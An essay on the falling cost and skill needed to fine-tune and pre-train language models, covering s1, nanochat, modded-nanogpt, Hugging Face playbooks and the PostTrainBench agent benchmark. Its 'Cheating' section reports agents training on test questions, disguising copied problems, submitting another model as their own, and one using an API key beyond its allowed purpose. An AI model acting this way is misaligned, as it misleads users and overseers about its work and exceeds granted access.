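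Tinker offers models with one billion to more than a trillion weights. In December 2025, Thinking Machines Lab announced that *Tinker* had added Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as well as models that accept images. The company's *Model Lineup* advises most customers to start from a model that has already been through post-training, and recommends base models only for research or for people who intend to do all the post-training themselves.

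In July 2026 the company added its own model, Inkling, which it trained from scratch and published with full weights, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). The model has 975 billion weights, of which 41 billion are active for any one token. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is concentrating on customisation rather than on beating OpenAI or Anthropic in benchmarks. Even this company, which had raised $2 billion in its first funding round, used data from other open models, including another Kimi model, in Inkling's final training phase. Willison (2026), a software developer who reviews new models, found almost nothing of interest in the account of Inkling's training data.

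Thinking Machines Lab changed the order of release for a later model. In November 2026, it offered Inkling 2 Small, a model with 594 billion weights, for fine-tuning on Tinker while the weights were still private. It planned to publish them a week later, after outside safety testing (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026).

Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service normally let customers download the models they train and use them elsewhere. A company can refuse a job, but once a customer has downloaded the model, the company has no more control over it than the publisher of any open-weight model. Nobody can refuse the job when someone runs a training framework on a private computer. The steps are the same whatever the training examples contain, which is why some researchers regard easy fine-tuning as a reason not to release weights.

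### Cheap recipes for reasoning

The prices that made headlines in 2025 came from recipes for turning an ordinary model into one that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced such a model, o1, in 2024 without explaining how it worked, and researchers tried to reproduce the effect. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest method that would work. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning in 26 minutes on 16 H100s. That is about seven GPU-hours, or $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars.

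Preparing the 1,000 examples took far more work than the training run. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They discarded badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. From these they drew questions across 50 subject areas, favoring those with long chains of reasoning, and added 384 that they considered good enough to skip the filtering.

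To make the finished model reason for longer, they used a program that blocked it from stopping when it was about to answer and inserted the word "Wait". The model then often checked its work and corrected a mistake. If it reasoned for too long, the program cut it off and made it answer.

Muennighoff and colleagues compared the resulting model, s1, with other models on mathematics competition problems (AIME and MATH) and doctoral-level science questions (GPQA). The scores are percentages, and several come from the other developers' own reports.

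| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting point | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled version | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | not disclosed | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
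| OpenAI o1 | not disclosed | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |

The AIME test has only 30 problems. Qwen solved 8, s1 solved 15, and the "Wait" trick raised that to 17. The rise from 8 to 15 is a real gain, but the two extra problems could be luck. s1 beat o1-preview at mathematics but was well behind it on the science questions, and it scored below the full o1 on everything.

All the models in the middle four rows started from Qwen2.5 32B, so Alibaba had already paid for the pre-training, and each learned its reasoning from a stronger model's answers. Muennighoff and colleagues also used Claude to grade and sort their questions. The seven GPU-hours don't include any of this, or the runs that compared ways of choosing examples. Even at the smallest scale, Shekswess also started from an existing model in *tiny reasoning language model*, fine-tuning one with only 135 million weights in three stages, on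 conversation, reasoning, and a preference for better reasoning.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents s1 as part of a larger project, concludes that the ability to reason was already "latent in pretrained weights" and that the 1,000 examples brought it out. *Deep Learning for Physicists* links this to the broader hypothesis that models acquire almost all their knowledge and ability in pre-training, while post-training teaches them how to present it. The table only partly supports this, because DeepSeek's distilled model learned from 800 times as many examples and did better on every test. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether training on 1,000 examples could match that model's results.

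Qwen may also have been an unusually good starting point. Thinking Machines Lab avoided Qwen models in its main reinforcement-learning tests because Alibaba had pre-trained them on data that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what later training adds. The $14 of training therefore produced a strong reasoner only because Alibaba had already published a strong model.

### What users still need to know

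Suppose a museum wants a model that drafts catalogue entries in its house style. With several thousand old entries, it could use any of the tools above to train an adapter within a day. The curators would still have to decide which entries to use, since some may be out of date or in a style the museum has abandoned, and hundreds may describe nearly identical coins.

More data would not make up for badly chosen examples. Dettmers and colleagues found that a set of 9,000 examples produced a better chatbot than one of 450,000. When Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 questions at random, or by length or variety alone, scores on AIME were around 30% lower on average, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain. A good set can also include solutions that look wrong. Their automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the final 1,000 solutions correct, and they deliberately kept the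 others because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. The strongest argument for easy tools is that the curators know better than any engineer what a good catalogue entry looks like. However, they may not know how to turn that knowledge into a balanced set of examples.

Next, the museum has to find out whether the new model is any better. Tinker customers can send it test prompts during training, but someone has to decide what to ask and what counts as a good reply. A falling error during training shows only that the model is getting better at imitating the examples. The curators would need to keep some entries out of training, make sure similar coins aren't split between the training and test entries, and compare the new model's writing with what the original model produces when given clear instructions. They should also check whether the model has got worse at anything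 else.

Evaluating a fine-tuned model is hard even for specialists. Dettmers and colleagues reported that their best chatbot, after a day's training on one graphics card, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance on a chatbot benchmark. They also warned that chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy, that a good score on one did not imply a good score on another, and that human judges and GPT-4 sometimes disagreed strongly about which model was better. A newcomer who missed these warnings might conclude too readily that anyone with a graphics card could now reproduce ChatGPT. Dettmers and colleagues also looked for questions on which their own chatbot failed, and a beginner would find it much easier to follow their training instructions than to adopt that habit.

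Sometimes it is better not to fine-tune at all. If the museum wanted a model to tell visitors which objects are on display this week, an adapter would be a bad way to store the answer. The list changes, and a model that has learned some of it may make up plausible entries for the rest. A program could more simply look up the current list and include it in each request. A reasoning recipe would not help much either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) made 14 reasoning models think for longer, in some cases by inserting "Wait" as Muennighoff and colleagues had, and found that this was not yet effective for tasks that depend heavily on factual knowledge.

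For the catalogue entries, too, the museum should first try putting clear instructions and a few sample entries in the request. Hu and colleagues noted in 2021 that GPT-3 performed considerably better when fine-tuned than when shown a few examples, but models have since become much better at following instructions, so the advantage may now be smaller. Fine-tuning makes most sense when the style is fixed, the volume is large, or a small, cheap model has to match a large model on one narrow task. The tools give little help with this decision because people normally open them after making it, and companies that sell fine-tuning have little reason to discourage customers from using it.

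## How far tutorials and open code help with training from scratch

Fine-tuning tools start from a model that somebody else has pre-trained, so a group with no suitable base model has to pre-train its own. Good free code and advice exist for that too, but most of the code is meant for small models. The best-known example is nanochat, public code by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who is also known for his free courses. In January 2026, nanochat took about three hours and about $73 to train a model that beat OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of standard tests. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019.

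### What nanochat does

Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's comparison of the cost of two training runs. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, which comes to $43,008. Karpathy rented one machine with eight H100s for 3.04 hours at about $24 an hour, which comes to about $73. He estimates that the cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Both totals cover a single successful run and exclude salaries and earlier experiments.

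To count as beating GPT-2, a model must score more than 0.256525 on CORE, which combines 22 tests, including school science questions and multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Karpathy's January model scored 0.2585. The timing covers only pre-training and, according to the project documentation on Mintlify, excludes testing and logging. Contributors must also report a second measure, because CORE scores can be noisy.

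GPT-2's score is a low bar by current standards. *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), the project's guide, compares talking to the cheapest model to talking to a kindergartener. Willison reports in *nanochat* that when he asked an early version about dogs, it claimed to be a veterinary doctor who had worked with more than 1,000 of them.

At its launch in October 2025, the code had about 8,000 lines and covered every stage from raw text to a chat window. The user rents a machine and starts one script. The script builds the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, and pre-trains the model on about 24 GB of web text that Karpathy had already selected and shuffled. It then trains the model on 568,000 conversations, quiz questions and arithmetic problems, fine-tunes it on another 21,400 examples, and tests it. A second command sets up a web page where the user can talk to the model.

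The user sets only one important number, the depth, which is the number of layers in the model. The code uses the depth to work out the width of each layer, the learning rate, how long to train, and several settings that specialists would otherwise tune by trial and error. Anyone who wants a bigger model raises the depth and pays for more hours. An outsider could do this from the start. A model card on Hugging Face documents a larger run that a user began on 13 October 2025, with a projected time of about 10.5 hours and a cost of about $250.

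The automation works best on the hardware Karpathy intended. Users whose graphics cards have less than 80 GB of memory must lower a setting until the job fits, and the guide warns that those with very small cards will "have to know a bit more" and get creative.

### The speed contest behind it

When nanochat came out, it took about 12 hours on the same machine to train a model slightly better than GPT-2. Fifteen weeks later it took three hours. Karpathy says many of the improvements came from modded-nanogpt, a public contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024.

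The contest grew out of Karpathy's earlier teaching code. His nanoGPT had about 300 lines for the model and 300 for the training loop. According to the notes in *nanoGPT*, it could reproduce the smallest GPT-2 in about four days on eight A100s, the generation of chips before the H100. In May 2024 his llm.c, with about 4,000 lines, did the same in 90 minutes for $20, also on eight A100s (Willison, 2024, *28th May 2024*). The two programs used different training text, so the comparison is only rough.

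Contestants in modded-nanogpt compete to train a model of about 124 million weights in the least time, all using eight H100s and the same collection of text. Training must bring the model's error down to 3.28, which means that it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. Record holders have to publish their code. The time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, over 77 records.

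METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted these records by the origin of the main idea. It used an AI assistant to classify them, so the boundaries are rough. Ideas copied directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas adapted from elsewhere made it 3 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest made it 1.6 times faster. Multiplied together, these give the overall speedup of about 31 times. One record, a 30% speedup, came essentially from switching to a newly released library. The first 20 records contained only one invention, the Muon optimiser, which is a new rule for adjusting the weights. Large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it, and nanochat uses it too.

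Nanochat has its own leaderboard, with stricter rules about what counts as an improvement. A change has to work at every model depth, so contributors can't simply tune the code for one model size. In early February, Karpathy cut the training time from 3.04 to 2.76 hours, first by storing numbers in 8 bits during training and then by processing more text at each step. In March, switching the training text to a dataset from Nvidia cut it to 2.02 hours. Anyone who runs the script now gets the better dataset without needing to know why it is better.

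The latest nanochat record, set on 14 March 2026, is 1.65 hours, or about $40, with a score of 0.2626. It was still the latest in RepoPilot's June summary, *karpathy/nanochat* (2026). The software company Apidog attributes the improvement from 2.02 hours to an AI agent that Karpathy left to run experiments. In the modded-nanogpt contest, the group Recursive SI reached 77.34 seconds in June, according to a post in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026).

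### The labour inside a free script

Running these scripts takes far less skill than improving them. METR (2026) later estimated that the contest's records up to April 2026 took about 1,650 hours of work, worth about $250,000 at $150 an hour. Ten of the 38 contributors produced 90% of the speedup. METR had an AI model read each submission and corrected the results using interviews with two leading contributors, and it calls the estimate highly uncertain. The estimate also omits much of the time spent thinking. One of the two contributors estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, in addition to his time on individual records.

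In the interviews, contributors said most of their time went into ideas that failed. Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR also found that an original improvement took roughly eight times as much labour as a copied one for each 1% gain in speed.

Newcomers can learn, though. One contributor spent about 70 hours on his first record, mostly learning the code and the submission process. In May 2026 three students in a Yale course cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds, by changing about 15 lines. One student's account, *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), describes a couple of dozen failed branches. Some new optimisers needed more steps to warm up than the whole run contained. Several promising changes made each step faster but forced the program to recompile, which took longer than the time they saved. In other branches,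 bugs in the students' first drafts made it hard to know whether a change in the error meant anything. The students concluded that they could rarely beat a component that experts had tuned for months, and that adding a new component was easier than replacing an existing one.

They had a teacher, borrowed GPUs, and ideas from leading AI models, so they weren't relying on a tutorial alone. But the contest gave them the chance to fail many times quickly, which a tutorial can't offer. A run takes less than two minutes, and the result shows at once whether the idea worked.

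Much of the knowledge also exists only as code. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the improvements behind the later records had not appeared outside the contest's repository. A reader can copy them exactly, but would have to work out from the discussion and code why they help and whether they would help a different model.

### Where the 600-fold fall came from

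Much of the 600-fold fall in cost has nothing to do with skill, so the fall alone doesn't show that pre-training now takes very little skill. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach (2026) separates some of the causes by comparing OpenAI's 2019 run with a reproduction that Karpathy made in 2024 for $672. By January 2026 the cost had fallen to $73, about a ninefold improvement since Karpathy's run.

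| Cause | How many times cheaper |
|---|---|
| Chips that do more operations per dollar, 2019 to 2024 | about 10 |
| Better text, and better use of it, 2019 to 2024 | about 3 |
| Code that keeps the chips busier, 2019 to 2024 | about 2 |
| All changes from 2024 to January 2026, mostly methods and data | about 9 |

The four numbers multiply to a little under 600. Gundlach's own figure for code is 2.25 because he starts from a 2019 cost of $50,000. He warns that his price and data estimates could each be wrong by a factor of four, so the contribution of code might be anywhere from negligible to fairly large. The last row is even rougher because Karpathy used a different test to compare his 2024 model with GPT-2, and the price of renting an H100 fell slightly in between.

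The tenfold gain from chips helps everyone who rents one and requires no new knowledge. It also makes mistakes cheaper, so a beginner can learn by repeating a run that would once have used up the whole budget.

The gain from data came partly from choosing better text, but Gundlach thinks much of it came from using the text better. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, whereas Karpathy had enough good text to use each passage once. He also knew better how much text suits a model of a given size. That was a research question in 2019, but a beginner now gets the answer with the script, as a line of code that multiplies the number of weights by a fixed ratio.

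Writing code that keeps chips busy used to require engineers who knew the hardware well, but standard libraries now supply most of that code. The speed contest began with well-optimised code, and Gundlach found that software improvements of this kind made training only about 1.1 times faster from 2024 to 2026. Nearly all the speedup came from reaching the target with fewer operations.

So cheaper chips account for about a tenfold fall, and better methods, data and code for about 60-fold. Those improvements took a great deal of skill to find, but people can reuse them with almost none if they want a model much like the one the code already trains.

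### How fast methods improve

Researchers call the fall in the computing needed for a given result algorithmic progress, usually leaving out gains from cheaper chips. Gundlach's estimate from the speed contest is about 1.6-fold a year for a fixed model size and fixed data, or about 2.2-fold with progress in data included. He compares this with a well-known earlier estimate of 2.8-fold by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compiled results from published papers.

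If the computing needed for a fixed result falls 1.6-fold a year, a tenfold drop takes about five years, compared with a little over two years at 2.8-fold.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. METR notes that Parker Whitfill put the total speedup since GPT-2 at 707-fold on fixed hardware, while Gundlach found about a 75-fold improvement in cost, although both arrived at 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year when they counted only operations. Whitfill's figure includes gains from making chips work faster, such as by using arithmetic with fewer bits. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, points out that the totals can miss this kind of work. As chips get faster and developers connect more of them, engineers have to work hard just to keep them as busy as before. An outsider comparing one year with a later one would see no improvement, although the bigger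 model would have been impossible without that work.

Ho told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that a lack of good data had made his model hard to fit. His study also did not measure progress on practical tasks such as coding and mathematics. Neil Thompson, a co-author, thought the results showed that each year more users gain access to levels of performance once out of reach.

Gundlach's other work makes this less clear. In experiments on methods from 2012 to 2023, he and his colleagues found that the main gains grew with the amount of computing, so the developers of the largest models benefited most. Gains on small models may also not carry over to larger ones. Gundlach reports that Jordan does not expect some of the contest's tricks to work on larger models, and METR makes the same point about training 124 million weights compared with 100 billion or more. Gains differ even between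 two small projects. Training in the contest has become about 31 times faster since 2024, while the cost of matching GPT-2 with nanochat has fallen only about ninefold. However, the two projects had different starting points, and nanochat's rules exclude tricks that work at only one size.

I think 1.6-fold is the safer figure for someone following public recipes for small models, because it comes from complete, working code on fixed hardware.

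The higher figures may be more accurate for large developers, who also benefit from better data and from methods that help only at large scale.

### The distance left

The original $100 run of October 2025 took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the January run took 4.3 × 10¹⁹. The table compares the January run with larger models. The figures for the three middle models use a standard rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token of training text. Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

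| Model | Operations | Compared with nanochat |
|---|---|---|
| nanochat, January 2026 | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion weights | 2 × 10²³ | 4,600 times |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 3 × 10²³ | 7,300 times |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 1 × 10²⁴ | 24,000 times |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 12 million times |

With better methods, a developer could now match GPT-3 using fewer operations than OpenAI did, but would still need at least 10²³. At the January run's price per operation, 10²³ operations would cost about $170,000, and they would take nanochat's eight chips about 290 days. The operations used to train Grok 4 would cost about $840 million at the same price and take the eight chips about 4,000 years.

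If methods improved 1.6-fold a year and chip prices stayed the same, the $170,000 run would cost about $16,000 after five years. At 2.8-fold a year, it would cost about $1,000. A hobbyist could then afford to train a GPT-3-like model, but leading developers would have advanced too. They benefit from the same published methods and have been raising their spending on final runs by about 2.4-fold a year.

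Raising nanochat's depth setting is not enough to close this gap. The guide states that the project aims at models costing less than $1,000 from start to finish, and the code runs on a single machine. Larger models need many machines working together, which takes much more code. Nvidia's Megatron-LM, a widely used framework for pre-training, has tens of thousands of lines. A newcomer can read all of nanochat in a few days, but would probably have to use most of Megatron-LM without understanding how it works.

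### What the playbooks can teach

Hugging Face has done more than most organisations to explain training at this larger scale. For the *Ultra-Scale Playbook* (2025), its engineers ran more than 4,000 experiments on up to 512 GPUs to find out how best to divide training among many chips.

The simplest way to train on many chips is to give each one a complete copy of the model and a different batch of text. At each step the chips average their gradients, so the copies stay identical. This fails when the model doesn't fit on one chip. Full training at 32-bit precision takes about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.1 terabytes of memory, or at least 14 H100s. For a model this large, engineers can split each matrix across chips, which have to exchange partial results at every layer. They can also put different layers on different chips, but some chips may then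 have to wait for others.

Large runs combine these methods. The best combination depends on the size of the model, the memory of the chips and the speed of the connections between them, and a poor one can leave expensive chips idle. Engineers once gained this kind of knowledge mainly by working at a laboratory with hundreds of GPUs. Now anyone can read the results of the 4,000 experiments, which few individuals could afford to repeat.

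The *Smol Training Playbook* describes how the company used this knowledge to train SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens with 384 GPUs. The team had its own framework and experience from earlier models, and had already run a long series of small tests, but it still had to restart the main run after 1 trillion tokens.

The error had been falling normally, but the model was doing worse on tests than the team's previous, smaller model had at the same stage. The code had split each matrix between two chips and used the same random seed on both, so the two halves started with matching numbers when they should have been independent. The code ran without reporting a problem. The team found the fault only because it knew roughly what the scores should be, and a beginner with no earlier model for comparison might have let the run finish.

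Hugging Face has published the fix, so others can avoid this mistake. But a new model size or cluster can expose faults that never mattered before, and noticing them is largely a tacit skill.

The cost of learning this way rises with the size of the model. Someone who makes a mistake with nanochat loses an afternoon and less than $100. SmolLM3's restart threw away about an eleventh of the planned training, worth roughly $30,000 at nanochat's price per operation. An eleventh of a run like Grok 4's would be worth more than $75 million. According to METR, a developer may have to spend millions of dollars before knowing whether a new pre-training method works at the largest scale.

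### Two or three people

The *Smol Training Playbook* claims that two or three people with enough computing power could now pre-train a model like Llama 3. It also says people learn training by doing it, and advises teams to train models often because each one improves their skills. Both statements can be true if the two or three people have already trained several models, since the first is mainly about team size rather than skill.

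Other evidence, such as SpeakLeash's reliance on a small internal team in Poland, also supports a small number. But the Olmo 3 paper lists about thirty core contributors, who also prepared data, wrote software and did the post-training. A team of two or three can manage because it takes the framework, the cleaned text and the choice of settings from others, and without these it would need to be much larger. The claim also comes from a company that gives away training tools and so has reason to be optimistic about them, though its openness about the failed start makes the claim more credible.

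High salaries also suggest that the skill is scarce. METR treats $300,000 a year as a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher. Three such researchers would cost $900,000 a year, nearly three times the roughly $330,000 that SmolLM3's final run would cost at nanochat's price per operation. Experienced researchers can earn far more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a few senior people had received such offers.

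Companies pay a lot for experience, which suggests that tutorials haven't made it unnecessary. But the highest salaries don't show that everyone who pre-trains a model needs people that experienced. A researcher who makes an $840 million run 2% more efficient saves about $17 million, while the same improvement to a $170,000 run saves $3,400. Leading companies also pay for unpublished knowledge and the ability to find new methods. A group that only wants to match an older model can use published methods and accept some waste. It would still be wise to hire at least one person who has seen a large run go wrong.

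## AI agents that do the training work

Someone using Hugging Face's playbooks or Karpathy's scripts still has to run the commands, interpret the error messages and decide what to try next. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, can do all of this. It consists of a language model and a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the output to it. The model can therefore look for data, write a training script, run it, read the error if it crashes, and correct the script. Users describe the result they want and don't have to learn the steps.

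*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can post-train small models, and describes one run in detail. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours and one H100 GPU to make Google's Gemma 3 4B better at writing short Python functions. The agent first tested the base model on 20 of the test problems, and the model solved none. It then searched the web for programming examples and wrote a script to train an adapter on about 203,000 of them, with a filter to leave out any that matched the test. Nearly six hours later, the script hit a time limit with 38% of the work done. The agent checked how long it had left, cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again, this time successfully.

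The test program then failed to load the new model because a file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 also accepts images and expects a settings file for them. It downloaded the file, and the model scored 28.7%. Another round of training, on 30,000 examples, raised the score to 37.3%. The whole run cost $4.62 in Claude fees and at most $28 for chip time, at $2.50 to $3 an hour.

A beginner following a tutorial might have given up at either obstacle. An experienced practitioner would probably have timed the first few hundred steps and seen that the script could not finish. The agent made a beginner's mistake but recovered better than most beginners would. Both faults produced a message, unlike the bug that spoiled SmolLM3's first run.

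### PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues used four base models with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights: Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM3 3B and Gemma 3 4B. They paired each model with seven tests, for a total of 28 tasks. For each task, the agent got ten hours on one H100 GPU, internet access and a program for running the test, but no starter code, training data or settings. Epoch AI, which tracks the results, says nobody may help the agent during a run. The leading agents attempted every task three times.

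For each test, Rank and colleagues average an agent's scores across the four models. They then combine the seven averages, giving test i the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (makersᵢ − baseᵢ)

and scaling the weights so that they add up to 1. Here baseᵢ is the average score of the base models, and makersᵢ is the average score of the versions that the models' own makers post-trained. Tests on which post-training normally adds little therefore count for more. The competition mathematics test, AIME, has a gap of 27.5 points and a weight of about 23%. Function calling, in which a model has to write a correct request to another program, has a gap of 83.5 points and a weight of about 7%.

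The table gives the results from March 2026 for the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, in percent.

| Test | Base models | Base models shown a few examples | Claude Opus 4.6 | Makers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
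| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' score but reached less than half the score the models' makers achieved. The tripling is less impressive than it sounds because base models often fail by answering in the wrong format. For example, Qwen3 1.7B scored 8.5% on GPQA, where random guessing would give 25%. Putting a few sample answers in the prompt fixes much of this without training, and it raised the base models' score to 18.1%. The models Opus 4.6 trained did far better than that on function calling and about the same on most of the other tests. Without function calling, the base models given sample answers would have scored slightly higher. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly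 easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers, but thought that going much further would probably take distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods.

Agents beat the models' makers on a few narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma 3 4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version, and an agent raised SmolLM3 to 91%, against 84% for Hugging Face's. The makers had to produce a general assistant, whereas an agent could spend all ten hours on one test. The 89% also calls for some caution, because the function-calling questions are on Hugging Face's site under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on them in some of its runs on three of the four base models. Rank and colleagues replaced the score of any run they caught cheating with the base model's, so the 89% run presumably passed their checks.

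### Newer agents and a changed test

Later agents did much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2% on version 1.1 of the benchmark, which kept the seven tests. The models Sol trained averaged 69.5% on school mathematics and 64.0% on programming, well above what the base models score when given examples, so they had learned more than format. They still averaged only 7.5% on AIME.

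The maintainers then changed the test. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1.2, which drops function calling and scales up the weights of the other six component tests by about 8%. This lowers most agents' scores, because they did best on function calling. With the new weights, Opus 4.6's March score would be about 18.9% instead of 23.2%. The makers' versions would score about 48.4% instead of 51.1%, and the base models 8.0% instead of 7.5%. These conversions are approximate, because the maintainers also meant the new version to give more reliable scores and verdicts.

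Zheng and colleagues tested their agent on only one of the four base models, Qwen3 4B. They compared it with other agents' published leaderboard results from early November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 53.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 50.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 47.8%. The table compares Fable 5.1 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and with Alibaba's post-trained version of Qwen3 4B.

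| Test (version 1.2) | Qwen3 4B base | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Alibaba's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3.3 | 15.6 | 25.3 | 53.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 13.4 | 34.1 | 37.5 | 44.6 |
| Health advice | 13.4 | 23.9 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
| Programming | 36.6 | 74.7 | 81.1 | 77.4 |
| School mathematics | 41.9 | 85.8 | 91.0 | 93.8 |
| Creative writing | 3.4 | 54.3 | 93.7 | 86.8 |
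| Weighted average | 15.5 | 39.4 | 53.7 | 61.2 |

Fable 5.1 closed about 83% of the gap in test scores between the base model and Alibaba's version. In March, Opus 4.6 had closed about 36% of the equivalent gap, though that figure covers four base models and seven tests. Fable 5.1 beat Alibaba on three tests, but it trained a separate model for each test, while Alibaba's six scores all came from one model. A language model also grades the writing and health tests, so an agent can gain points by training its model to give the kind of answers the grader scores highly. On AIME, where each answer is either right or wrong and most of the work is teaching the model to reason, Fable 5.1 got less than half of Alibaba's score.

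Results also depend on the software around the agent's model, and on luck. Claude Opus 5 scored 50.2% in a program called Locus and 39.9% in Claude Code. About half of the difference comes from programming tasks, where the Claude Code entry has exactly the base model's score. The benchmark gives that score to runs that cheat or make the model worse.

### Cheating

Rank and colleagues forbade agents to train on test questions or to submit a different model, and they used another language model to check each run's code and data. This checker flagged 23 violations by five of the agents they added later. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times in its training data. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test and, in one case, changed the names of the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to fine-tune Qwen3 1.7B and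 then submitted Alibaba's finished version. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no violations, while Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, had the most, 12 in 84 runs. The checker can miss cheating or flag honest runs, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

In another case, GPT-5.1 Codex Max had an OpenAI account key that it was allowed to use only for scoring. Two and a half hours into the run, it mentioned the restriction in its notes. After several more hours of failed training, it used the key to generate training data anyway. Rank and colleagues think the instruction was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

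This kind of cheating gives researchers a wrong entry on a leaderboard, but it could completely mislead an ordinary user. Suppose the museum asked an agent to keep improving its catalogue model until the model did well on a set of reserved entries. If the agent trained the model on those entries, it would report an excellent score, but the model would be no better at describing new objects. To detect this, the curators would have to read the training script or test the model on entries the agent could not access.

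### Training skill that anyone can download

Several of the agents run on open-weight models. On Qwen3 4B, using Claude Code, GLM-5.2 scored 39.4%, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 39.0% and Opus 5 39.9%, though one failed task pulled down Opus 5's average. On version 1.1, Kimi K3 scored 32.0% and GLM-5.2 31.7%, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 32.9% but behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The best closed agents are clearly ahead, but people can download models with much of the same skill and run them on their own machines.

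Written guidance helps agents train models, much as tutorials help people. AutoTrainess gives an agent written guidance and a fixed workflow based on human training expertise. With it, GPT-5.4 scored 26.9% on version 1.1, compared with 19.0% on its own, though about two-thirds of the gain came from function calling. TrainExplorer addresses a different weakness, agents' tendency to stick with their first plan. Rank and colleagues found that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and spent its time adjusting the data and settings. Only some Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage.

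TrainExplorer therefore has one agent choose possible strategies from a library of more than 300 papers, while others write the code and analyse the results. It changes one component at a time so the agents can tell what caused an improvement. This raised GLM-5.2's score from 31.7% to 39.0%, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's in ordinary Codex. In a test on the smallest base model, removing either the library or the single-change rule made the system do worse.

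Developers can also fine-tune an agent to be better at training models. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, turned published research into 281 practice tasks and recorded stronger models working on them. Some agents made mistakes that a human novice might also make, such as training adapters on tiny datasets and leaving out the setting that tells a model when to stop writing. Others tried recipe after recipe without checking which answers were wrong. The researchers removed sessions like these and kept 324 good ones, which they split into 1,240 training examples.

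Fine-tuning on these examples raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion weights, from 13.1% to 30.0% on PostTrainBench. In the same set-up, GPT-5.5 scored 27.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 29.5%. Gao and colleagues made the tasks somewhat easier for all the agents by downloading useful datasets in advance, and they ran GPT-5.5 at only medium reasoning effort. They have published their training data, so others can repeat the fine-tuning. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes about 17.5 GB, so it might run on a good gaming graphics card, although long sessions need more memory.

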